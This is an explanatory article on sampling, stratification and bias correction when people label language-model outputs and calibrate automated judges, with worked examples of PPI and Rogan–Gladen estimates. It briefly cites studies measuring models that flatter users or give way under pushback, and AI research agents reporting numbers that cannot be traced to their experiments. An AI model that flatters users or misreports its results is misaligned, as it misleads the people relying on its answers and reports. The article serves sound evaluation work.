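# Stratified human labelling of model outputs: sampling across models and domains, calibrating automated judges, and checking agreement on small overlaps

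## What is being measured when people label a sample of model outputs?

To measure how often a language model does something, such as giving false answers or flattering the user, an evaluator has to collect many of its outputs and decide whether each one shows the behaviour. The pool is the full set of outputs the evaluator wants to make a claim about. A human label is one person's verdict on one output, based on a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what counts. A judge is an automated rater, usually another language model, that gives a verdict or score to every output in the pool.

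Human labelling costs more than automated judging, so people label only a sample of model outputs. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share using a language-model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, gives the usual reason for using a judge, which is that labelling every response by hand was not feasible. A judge scored them all, and an expert labelled 320. The sample has to be labelled carefully because errors in test labels carry over into the estimate, as *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues) points out.

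In a hypothetical example, six models answer prompts in four domains, which makes 24 combinations of model and domain, or cells. Each cell holds 1,000 outputs, so the pool holds 24,000. An automated judge flags 30% of them as breaking a rubric. People label 600 outputs, 25 drawn at random from each cell, and a second person independently labels 96 of the 600, four per cell.

### Four aims for one set of labels

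These 600 labels could serve four aims, and a sample that suits one of them can be quite bad for another.

The simplest aim is to estimate prevalence, the share of the 24,000 outputs that truly breaks the rubric. For this, the labelled outputs have to represent the pool, either because every output had the same chance of selection or because the analyst knows each output's chance and corrects for the differences.

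Comparisons between models are less precise, because each model has only 100 of the labels and the difference between two models includes the noise in both estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends scoring both models on the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt. This recovers some precision because some prompts are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

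Measuring the judge's errors calls for a different mix of outputs. A judge can flag a harmless output or miss a bad one, and people can only count misses if the sample contains enough bad outputs. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models give way when users challenge them, drew its 152 human-labelled items from a sample stratified by model and by outcome, so that it covered both cases where the model gave way and cases where it did not. That is sensible for checking a judge, but the unweighted share of items where the model gave way would be a poor estimate of how often the models do so, because the researchers chose the mix of outcomes.

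The remaining aim is to measure consistency, or whether two people using the same rubric reach the same verdict. This requires a second person's labels but not the judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* uses 320 expert labels to test the judge. It tests the codebook separately, with a second expert who relabelled 100 of the same responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

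*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, tells them to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. This is practical advice for human labelling because evaluators have usually spent the budget by the time they notice that they sampled for the wrong question.

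### What counts as one unit

Researchers also have to decide whether one item is an output, a whole conversation or a single claim inside an output, and the choice changes the measured rate. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), the unit is the answer, and annotators mark an answer as a hallucination if any specific claim in it fails their check. Suppose that one claim in twenty is false and that errors are independent. The claim-level rate is then 5%, but about 40% of answers with ten claims contain at least one false claim. Both figures are correct, but a reader who does not know the unit could mistake one for the other.

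*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) uses the individual claim as its unit. It labels 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI research agents, checking whether each number can be traced to the experiment it was supposed to describe. These claims are not independent, because an agent that confuses two of its runs in one table may well do it again in the next. Several outputs from one prompt are not independent either, because a prompt that makes a model fail once will tend to do so again. In a conversation, each reply depends on everything before it, which is why *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) argues against treating turns as rows in a flat table.

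The usual way to put a price on this is the design effect, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt, and ρ, the intra-class correlation, measures how similar the verdicts on outputs from the same prompt are, from 0 (no more similar than verdicts on outputs from different prompts) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent labels that would carry the same information. If the 600 labels covered only 100 prompts, with all six models answering each, and ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 2 and the effective sample size would be 300. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be 100.

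Real cases can be worse. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited Google's Gemini models for flattery and undue agreement, using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The intra-class correlation was a modest 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.15, so the sample was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the standard error was three times as large when it accounted for this grouping as when it treated the questions as independent.

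To estimate a rate, labels should be spread over as many separate prompts as possible, because outputs from the same prompt tend to be similar and extra labels on them add less information. This advice partly reverses when comparing models. Labelling their outputs on the same prompts helps because the prompt effects they share cancel out in the difference. Researchers with grouped data can still compute fair confidence intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single items. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* resamples questions, keeping the three answers to each question together, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues resample whole papers.

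### How precise 600 labels are

Random sampling selects the outputs that people will label by chance, with probabilities known in advance. In simple random sampling, every output has the same probability of being selected. A random sample can differ from the pool, and a small one often does, but because the selection is random, the likely size of the difference can be calculated.

That size is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from its own average when the sampling is repeated. For a share p estimated from n independent labels, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the procedure works as intended, about 95 of every 100 repeated samples produce an interval containing the true value. The pool's size hardly matters. Fogliato and colleagues correct for it by multiplying the squared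 standard error by one minus the fraction sampled, which is 0.975 for 600 outputs out of 24,000.

The table applies the formula to the example, assuming that no two labelled outputs share a prompt.

| Estimate for | Labels | 95% margin at a rate near 50% | 95% margin at a rate near 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 600 | ±4 points | ±2.4 points |
| One domain | 150 | ±8 points | ±5 points |
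| One model | 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| One cell | 25 | ±20 points | ±12 points |

Halving a margin of error takes four times as many labels, so precision falls quickly as the questions get narrower. At rates near 50%, the difference between two models' rates has a margin of about ±14 points. If the two models answered the same prompts and their verdicts correlated at 0.5, the margin would shrink to about ±10. If 12 of the 25 outputs in a cell break the rubric, the true rate for that cell could be anywhere from the high twenties to the high sixties in percentage terms.

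Even the ±20 is unreliable. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent items follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such intervals for samples smaller than a few hundred items. If none of the 25 outputs breaks the rubric, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a cell with a true rate of 11% would produce a clean set of 25 about one time in twenty. Kaur calculates that for a harm rate of 1%, it takes 299 clean outputs to keep the risk of a false all-clear to one in twenty.

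### How a judge can be wrong

The judge scores all 24,000 outputs, so it has no sampling error with respect to the pool. Its problem is bias, the difference between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value. Scoring more outputs does not reduce this bias.

Suppose the 600 labelled outputs came out as follows (illustrative numbers again, with the human label standing in for the truth).

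| | Human: breaks the rubric | Human: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Judge does not flag | 24 | 396 | 420 |
| Total | 150 | 450 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive outputs that the judge marks correctly, here 126 of 150, or 84%. Specificity is the share of truly negative outputs that it marks correctly, here 396 of 450, or 88%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out how they produce the judge's raw rate:

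judge's rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

With a prevalence of 25% this is 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.12, or 30%. The judge overstates the prevalence by five percentage points, even though it agrees with people on 87% of the outputs. False alarms outnumber misses because three times as many outputs lack the behaviour as show it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge generally tends to overstate rare behaviours and understate common ones. With the numbers above, the judge switches from overstating to understating at a prevalence of about 43%.

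Mean squared error (MSE) puts bias and sampling noise on one scale. It is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated sampling, and it equals the squared bias plus the squared standard error. The judge alone, with its five-point bias, has an MSE of 0.0025. The 600 human labels alone have an MSE of about 0.0003, so they are much more accurate for the pool as a whole. In a single cell, the 25 labels have an MSE of 0.0075, three times the judge's if its bias there is also five points. With these numbers, the judge has the lower MSE below 75 labels and the human labels have the lower MSE above 75, so both sources are worth keeping.

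### Common practice and a design fixed in advance

Yet evaluators often discard the human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the common routine. Researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample (items that happen to be at hand) and compute how well the judge agrees with the experts. If agreement clears some threshold, they rely on the judge alone. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, only 37.4% of the 679 papers that used a judge explicitly compared it with human verdicts.

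Kim objects that nobody justifies the size of these validation samples, and that high agreement does not prove that the judge and the humans are rating the same thing. Agreement also varies by subject matter. Kim cites work on empathic communication in which weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

A single agreement figure also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, people blindly re-marked 450 answers and agreed with the judge on 93%. Of the 31 disagreements, 22 were wrong answers that the judge had accepted and 9 were right answers that it had rejected, so the judge's marks overstated the agents' accuracy on that sample by about three percentage points. Agreement can be nearly useless as a measure when the cases being sought are rare.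 *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used models to check a set of sentence pairs, of which 5.5% were problem cases. A panel of models agreed with the human majority about 95% of the time but caught only 11% of the problem cases.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes an imagined researcher who carefully checks automated judges against human scores and still gets a false result. The data are 860 real student essays on four topics, and trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. A panel of six automated judges scored all the essays. Comparing the panel's scores with human scores on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic gave a weighted kappa of 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement". A standard test on the panel's scores then showed a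 difference between topics so large that chance alone would almost never produce it (p = 0.00019). This difference was an artefact of the panel marking one topic up and another slightly down, which the single agreement score pooled over all topics did not reveal.

Kim's alternative is a two-stage design in which the judge scores every output and people then label a subsample, drawn with probabilities the investigator sets. The target is still the human verdict, but the final estimate uses both the judge's scores and the human labels. Because the investigator knows the selection probabilities, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not invalidate it, and the investigator can calculate the number of labels beforehand. Arawjo adds that researchers must tune the judge on separate data, since a judge tuned on the labelled items will appear better on them than it really is.

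The example's 25 labels per cell follow this pattern, and because the cells are equal in size, the 600 labels represent the pool without reweighting. The design assumes that the human labels are correct. Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard and says that the framework does not address unreliable or inconsistent raters. In the example, only the 96 second labels provide any evidence about that assumption.

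## How should outputs be grouped before sampling?

The evaluator in the example uses stratified sampling, taking 25 outputs from each of the 24 cells rather than 600 at random from the whole pool. Each cell is a stratum, a group of outputs defined before labelling, from which the evaluator draws a set number at random. Strata can't overlap, and together they must cover the pool. *Stratified Sampling*, a set of course notes, calls a design quota sampling if it fills the groups by a non-random method.

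Only a random draw within each group lets the evaluator treat the labelled outputs as a guide to the rest. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out what a set of labels establishes without assumptions about the unlabelled outputs. If 150 of 600 labelled outputs are positive and another 23,400 are unlabelled, the true rate across all 24,000 could be anywhere from 0.6% to 98%.

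### The stratified mean

To estimate the rate for the pool, the evaluator computes the share of positives in each stratum's sample and averages these shares, counting each stratum by its size:

stratified mean = Σ W_h × p_h

Here p_h is the share of positives among the labels from stratum h, and W_h is the stratum weight, meaning the stratum's share of the pool. Because the draws in different strata are independent, the variance (the squared standard error) is also a sum:

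variance = Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × s_h²/n_h

Stratum h contains N_h outputs, of which people label n_h. The sample variance of those labels is s_h². For yes-or-no verdicts, it equals p_h(1 − p_h) × n_h/(n_h − 1), where p_h is the share of labelled outputs that received a yes.

With 25 labels from each equal-sized cell, the plain average of the 600 labels equals the stratified mean. This no longer holds when the sampling rates differ. Suppose the evaluator had instead grouped the outputs by the judge's verdict and labelled 300 flagged and 300 unflagged ones. In the illustrative results of the previous section, 70% of flagged outputs and 5.7% of unflagged ones broke the rubric, so about 227 of the 600 labels would be positive, a plain average of 38%. But flagged outputs are only 30% of the pool, so the stratified mean is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5.7%, or 25%.

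### When grouping makes the estimate more precise

A simple random sample of 600 outputs should contain about 180 flagged ones, but by chance it could contain 200, and the estimate would then probably be too high. Stratifying by verdict removes this error because the evaluator fixes the number of flagged outputs in advance. The remaining error comes from differences between outputs within each stratum.

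The algebra makes this exact. If p is the rate in the whole pool, then

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²

The first sum is the variation within strata, and the second is the variation between them. Both contribute to the error of a simple random sample. If each stratum's share of the labels equals its share of the pool, only the first contributes to the error of a stratified sample. Grouping therefore helps to the extent that the strata's true rates differ.

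They have to differ quite a lot. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare four ways of sampling 600 outputs when the overall rate is 25%. For the second row, the six models' rates are 15%, 19%, 23%, 27%, 31% and 35%. For the last row, the rate is 2% in the 40% of the pool that the judge scores lowest, about 11% in the next 30%, and 55% and 85% in the top two bands, which hold 15% each.

| Strata | Variation within strata | 95% margin | Simple random labels needed for the same margin |
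|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.188 | ±3.5 points | 600 |
| Six models | 0.183 | ±3.4 points | 615 |
| Judge's verdict | 0.101 | ±2.5 points | about 1,120 |
| Four score bands | 0.093 | ±2.4 points | about 1,210 |

Grouping outputs by the judge's verdict helps as much as adding about 500 labels. Grouping by model helps only as much as adding 15, even though the worst model breaks the rubric more than twice as often as the best. Verdicts help more because the judge, despite its errors, separates a group in which 70% of outputs break the rubric from one in which fewer than 6% do.

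Fogliato and colleagues show that with large strata and proportional sampling, a stratified sample is never less precise than a simple random one. In their tests on image classifiers, the gain in precision ranged from none to about tenfold. With finite strata, precision can fall slightly if the true rates are all equal, but with 24 strata of 1,000 outputs each, the variance would rise by only about 0.1%.

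### Model and domain, verdict, or score

Grouping by model and domain adds little precision for the pool, but it controls how many labels each cell gets. A simple random sample of 600 would put 25 labels in the average cell, but the count would vary with a standard deviation of about five, so one cell might well get 15 labels and another 35. That is too uneven for an evaluator who wants to compare models or report on each domain. Model and domain are also known for every output before any judge has run, so these strata don't depend on the judge's quality.

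Grouping outputs by the judge's verdict lets the evaluator control how many flagged and unflagged outputs people see, which matters most when either kind is scarce. The evaluator should freeze the judge's prompt and version before sampling starts. If someone improves the judge later, the labels remain usable because the selection probabilities are still known, but the sample may not have the intended mix of the new judge's verdicts.

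Many judges also give a score, such as a probability that the output breaks the rubric. Grouping outputs into bands by score can separate clear cases from doubtful ones that have the same verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper on correcting judges' errors, divides its judge's confidence scores into bands with equal numbers of outputs. Fogliato and colleagues set the bands with k-means, a standard clustering method, to make the predicted scores within each band as similar as possible. They prove that this is the best partition under proportional sampling if the scores are the best possible predictions. In their experiments, grouping images by predicted correctness generally gave more precise estimates than grouping them by visual features.

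Scores can be used to group outputs even if they are inaccurate as probabilities. If outputs with a score of 0.9 break the rubric only 60% of the time, the stratified mean is still correct on average, because the band's size is known and its sample is random. A bad score only makes the strata less useful. Choi and colleagues tested this with the confidence that models report in their own answers, which was often far too high. On one exam with text and images, one model's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 59.6 percentage points. The researchers then treated most of the answer key for another exam as missing, and estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from samples stratified by its stated confidence. Over 5,000 repetitions at each budget, the estimates showed almost no bias relative to the true accuracy of 80.54%.

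For estimating prevalence, outputs should be grouped by a judge score that runs from almost certainly clean to almost certainly bad. If the score measures only how certain the verdict is, the highest band mixes outputs rated almost certainly clean with outputs rated almost certainly bad, and these two groups have very different rates of bad outputs.

Researchers sometimes sample more heavily near the judge's cut-off, where they expect most of the errors. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) did so in an audit of whether people in a face recognition test set also appeared in the training set. Reviewers, who didn't see the scores or bands, examined image sheets for 10 flagged people from each of six bands of similarity score, then for another 20 from each of the two bands nearest the cut-off. Since the sampling rates differed, the paper weights each band's confirmed share by the number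 of flagged people in that band, which gives the stratified mean.

### Too many groups

Combining all these groupings would leave too few labels in each stratum, because each grouping multiplies the number of strata. Crossing the 24 cells with the judge's verdict gives 48 strata, with an average of 12 or 13 labels each. Crossing the cells with five score bands instead gives 120 strata, with an average of five labels each. If the evaluator also separates short, medium and long prompts, those 120 strata become 360, with an average of fewer than two labels each.

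Each stratum needs at least two labels to estimate its variance, because the formula for s_h² divides by zero with only one. Even two labels give a very rough estimate for a single stratum, since with yes-or-no verdicts s_h² can only be 0 if they match or 0.5 if they differ. Combining many strata gives a steadier estimate for the whole pool. Still, a small number of strata is probably enough, since going from two verdict groups to four score bands in the table above narrowed the margin by only a tenth of a point.

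Proportional sampling can also give a fractional number of outputs, which is a smaller problem. If the judge flags 30% of a cell, a sample of 25 should contain 7.5 flagged outputs. The evaluator has to take seven or eight, and the weights correct for the difference.

When several features matter, an evaluator can balance each one separately instead of crossing them. Falorsi and Righi (2008), in *A balanced sampling approach for multi-way stratification designs for small area estimation*, address surveys in which the crossed strata would outnumber the whole sample. For example, with 600 labels to spread over six models, four domains, five score bands and ten sources of prompts, crossing the features makes 1,200 strata, while balancing them separately requires controlling only 25 totals, such as the number of labels for each model. A balanced sample is drawn at random so that its weighted totals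 match the pool's known totals as closely as whole numbers allow. *Enhanced Cube Implementation For Highly Stratified Population* (2021) gives a faster way to draw such samples when there are many strata, including when the intended count in a stratum isn't a whole number. The simple variance formula doesn't apply to balanced samples, so the analyst needs an approximation.

A simpler method, which needs no special software, is to sort each cell's 1,000 outputs by judge score, pick a random starting point among the first 40, and take every 40th output from there. This yields 25 outputs spread evenly over the scores without creating extra strata. It has a similar drawback, because each cell involves only one random choice, which is not enough for an unbiased estimate of the variance.

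### Two validation samples from 2026

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models propose formulas for scientific data. Language-model judges decide whether a formula is scientifically valid, whether it recovers a hidden law, and whether the model reproduced a published formula from memory. To check the judges, the researchers drew 135 items for each of these three scores, 15 from each of nine models, and spread each model's 15 as evenly as possible over the judge's output levels. The judge had given the lowest hidden-law score on only about two tasks, so they merged that level with the next one. Within these groups, they also spread the items over six scientific fields and two types of task, though they had too few items to cover every combination.

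Five experts labelled every item without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and their majority verdict served as the human label. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 between judge and experts for memorisation, 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for the hidden law. The hidden law figure is a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large ones. Exact agreement was 89%, 92% and 66.7%, respectively. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 on memorisation, from 0.82 to 0.91 on validity and from 0.74 to 0.90 on the hidden law. On validity, the judge therefore agreed with the expert majority about as well as the two experts who agreed least did with each other.

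Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, studied how often models make things up about their users. They gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked for something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. A judge sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes: grounded in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype, or fabricated. One annotator, blind to the judge's verdicts, labelled 400 claims, 100 from each of the judge's classes. The annotator and the judge agreed on 89.8% of claims (kappa 0.863). Agreement was 95.0% (kappa 0.900) when the only question was whether a claim was either a stereotype or fabricated, which the paper calls over-inference.

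Sun and colleagues required each of the four classes to include at least eight of the 12 models, five of the six tasks and 20 of the 150 invented users. A random sample of 100 claims would nearly always meet these minimums, so they hardly change the selection probabilities. Crossing the classes with models and tasks would have made 288 strata for 400 labels.

### What unweighted results describe

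Both samples contain far more of the rarer verdicts than the pool does. Huang and colleagues say that their figures describe the judges' reliability on the validation sample, not average agreement over the raw benchmark output. This is a legitimate measure, because an even spread lets the researchers examine every level with similar precision and stops one common class from dominating kappa. But the 89% figure is not the share of all the judge's verdicts that experts would accept.

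Precision, the share of flagged outputs that break the rubric, needs no weights because it concerns only one stratum, and a random sample from that stratum estimates it directly. In the sample of Sun and colleagues, the annotator confirmed 99 of the 100 grounded verdicts, 79 of the reasonable ones, 85 of the stereotypes and 96 of the fabrications. Sensitivity, the share of actual stereotypes that the judge flagged, does need weights because the stereotypes it missed are scattered over the other classes.

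The published figures are enough to calculate the weighted results. Averaged over the 12 models, the judge called 25.9% of claims grounded, 32.5% reasonable, 10.5% stereotypes and 31.1% fabricated. With these weights, agreement is 90.1%, almost the same as before. But the judge's sensitivity to stereotypes falls from 90% to about 76%, because the annotator found five stereotypes among the claims the judge called reasonable and four among those it called fabricated, and each of these classes is about three times as common in the pool as the stereotype class.

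Weighting also changes the main finding slightly. The judge labelled 41.6% of claims as over-inference, which is the paper's headline rate. The annotator found over-inference in 52% of the 400 sampled claims, but that sample was split evenly between classes. Weighting corrects for the split and gives a stratified mean of about 45.5%. If the annotator is right, the models over-infer about their users somewhat more often than the headline rate suggests.

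*Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a feature of Meta's Threads app that lets people ask in plain language for more or less of a topic. A judge had marked 48,876 pairs of request and post as relevant (32,526), partly relevant (14,138) or irrelevant (2,212). The researchers drew 90, 120 and 90 pairs from these groups, deliberately over-representing the rarer ones, and 296 pairs had enough evidence to label. The judge had marked 89 of the labelled pairs as relevant, or 30%, against 66.55% in the full set. People agreed on 84 of the 89, a precision of 94.4%, which needs no weighting because all 89 came from the same group. People considered 176 of the labelled pairs relevant, and the judge had marked only 84 of these (48%) as relevant. Weighting by the size of each group raises this share to just over 76%.

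### Rare behaviours

The distortion is worst when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the judge now flags only 5% of the 24,000 outputs (1,200) and leaves 22,800 unflagged. People label 100 outputs from each group and find 70 positives among the flagged ones and 2 among the unflagged (illustrative numbers).

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives | 36% | 5.4% |
| Agreement between judge and people | 84% | 97% |
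| Sensitivity | 97% | 65% |
| Specificity | 77% | 98% |

Without weighting, the judge seems to catch nearly all the bad outputs but raise many false alarms. Weighting the results reverses both findings. Of the 1,200 flagged outputs, 70% (840) are bad, and of the 22,800 unflagged outputs, 2% (456) are bad, so the judge misses about a third of the bad outputs. Specificity is high because nearly all the clean outputs are in the unflagged group.

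Weighted sensitivity is the right quantity to estimate, but the estimate is very noisy because each positive in the unflagged sample stands for 228 outputs, compared with 12 for each positive in the flagged sample. With one unflagged positive instead of two, the estimated sensitivity would be 79%, and with three it would be 55%. Two positives in a sample of 100 give an exact 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7% for the unflagged group's rate. Even if the flagged group's rate of 70% were known perfectly, sensitivity could be anywhere from 34% to 94%.

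If people find no positives among the 100 unflagged outputs they label, the estimated sensitivity is 100%, weighted or not. The standard error of zero is misleading, as it is for a clean cell of 25. At a true rate of r, the chance of drawing 100 clean outputs is (1 − r)^100, which stays above 5% until r reaches 2.95%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels. A rate of 2.95% among the 22,800 unflagged outputs would mean about 670 misses against 840 hits, for a sensitivity of only 56%.

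Wang and colleagues met this case when people found no irrelevant pairs among the 89 that their judge had called relevant. The exact interval for the share of such pairs that are irrelevant has an upper limit of about 4%. The zero also depends on the labels being right. Using a separate model that accounted for some raters being stricter than others, they estimated the rate at about 2%.

Ruling out a large number of misses takes many labels. To be 95% confident that the misses in the example number less than a tenth of the hits, the evaluator would need to label about 810 unflagged outputs and find no misses. Splitting the unflagged group by judge score can help to find misses, since they probably cluster just below the cut-off, but it does little to lower the upper bound on their number. If 20,000 outputs have very low scores and people label 50 of them without finding a miss, that stratum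 could still contain over 1,100 misses. To lower that bound, the evaluator has to label more low-scoring outputs or assume that the judge seldom gives a bad output such a low score, which is one of the things the labels were meant to check.

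## How are human labels combined with a judge's verdicts?

An evaluator can use the human labels to correct the bias in the judge's rate. If the judge is good enough, the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from the labels alone.

In this example, we ignore the cells and treat the 600 labelled outputs as a simple random sample of the pool. The numbers below are again illustrative, and are for a slightly better judge than before.

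| | Human: breaks the rubric | Human: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 130 | 45 | 175 |
| Judge does not flag | 14 | 411 | 425 |
| Total | 144 | 456 | 600 |

Human labellers found that 24% of the sampled outputs break the rubric. The judge flagged 29.2% of the sample but 30% of the pool, so the sample happens to contain slightly too few flagged outputs. Most flagged outputs do break the rubric, so 24% is probably a little low. The corrections below all raise it, by different amounts.

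### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced, starts from the judge's rate in the pool and removes the judge's average error, which it estimates from the labelled items:

PPI estimate = judge's rate in the pool + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled items

With a yes coded as 1 and a no as 0, the difference is +1 for each of the 14 violations the judge missed, −1 for each of its 45 false alarms, and 0 for the other 541 outputs. The average is (14 − 45)/600, or −5.2 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 30% − 5.2%, or 24.8%.

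This method works without knowing why the judge errs. Because the labelled items are a random sample, a poor judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. In this case, most of the differences between the human labels and the judge's verdicts are zero, so the differences vary less than the human labels do (a variance of 0.096 against 0.182). The estimate is therefore as precise as one from about 1,140 human labels alone.

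A weak judge makes the estimate noisier. Suppose half the outputs break the rubric, and the judge is right 60% of the time both on those that do and on those that don't. The differences between the human labels and the judge's verdicts then have a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the human labels themselves. Combining 600 human labels with this judge's verdicts gives an estimate as noisy as one from 375 human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) notes that plain PPI's mean squared error can be arbitrarily worse than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

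### Undoing the judge's error rates

An older correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for automated judges. It starts from the equation for the judge's raw rate given in the first section. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

judge's rate = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

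and solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (judge's rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 130/144, or 90.3%, and specificity is 411/456, or 90.1%. The estimate is (0.300 + 0.901 − 1)/(0.903 + 0.901 − 1) = 0.201/0.804, or 25.0%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the variance grows with 1/J². In that paper's case study, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Its J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, where the formula breaks down. For a J this low, the paper recommends treating every estimate with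 more caution, since switching to another correction often won't improve the result.

The formula can also produce impossible values. If the judge in the example flagged only 8% of another pool, which is below its false-alarm rate of 9.9%, the estimated prevalence would be about −2%. Lee and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

They prefer this correction despite its noise because, unlike PPI, it still works when the labelled set has a different share of positives from the pool. It can do this because it needs only the judge's error rates, but those must be the same in both.

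### The weight on the judge

When all the labels come from one random sample of the pool, a little algebra puts both corrections in the same form:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in the pool − judge's rate on the labelled items)

The human rate is 24%, and the bracket is 30% − 29.2%, or 0.83 percentage points. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, setting it to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 1/J, here 1.24, gives Rogan–Gladen.

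Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose the λ that makes the variance as small as possible. For an average, this is the covariance between human labels and judge's verdicts, divided by the variance of the verdicts. (If the judge's pool rate leaves out the labelled items, λ shrinks slightly to compensate.) With yes-or-no verdicts, it is simply the share of violations among flagged outputs minus the share among unflagged ones:

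λ = 130/175 − 14/425 = 0.743 − 0.033 = 0.71

Replacing an unflagged output with a flagged one adds 0.71 violations on average, so the correction should add 0.71 violations for each flagged output missing from the sample. PPI adds 1 and Rogan–Gladen adds 1.24. PPI++ adds 0.71, which gives an estimate of 24% + 0.71 × 0.83%, or 24.6%.

The stratified mean, with flagged and unflagged outputs as the strata, gives the same estimate, 0.3 × 74.3% + 0.7 × 3.3%. PPI++ with a yes-or-no judge in effect stratifies the outputs after sampling, so it adds little if the evaluator has already stratified finely by judge score.

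| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin | Human labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 24.0% | ±3.4 points | 600 |
| PPI++ | 0.71 | 24.6% | ±2.2 points | about 1,400 |
| PPI | 1 | 24.8% | ±2.5 points | about 1,140 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.24 | 25.0% | ±3.0 points | about 800 |

The estimates are close, but the margins differ considerably. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this order holds generally in large samples. With an imperfect but informative yes-or-no judge, PPI++ is more precise than PPI, and PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. This is because the best λ is never above 1, the weight PPI uses, while Rogan–Gladen's weight, 1/J, is never below 1. Rogan–Gladen's weight is therefore always at least as far above the best λ as PPI's is.

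How much PPI++ gains depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the ratio of the two variances:

variance of PPI++ / variance of human labels alone = 1 − (1 − labelled share) × ρ²

In the example, only 2.5% of the pool has labels, so the labelled share hardly matters. The judge agrees with people on 90% of outputs, but the correlation is only 0.76. Its square is 0.57, so the variance falls to about 43% of what it was. A judge would need a correlation of about 0.95 to make each label as informative as ten labels used without a judge.

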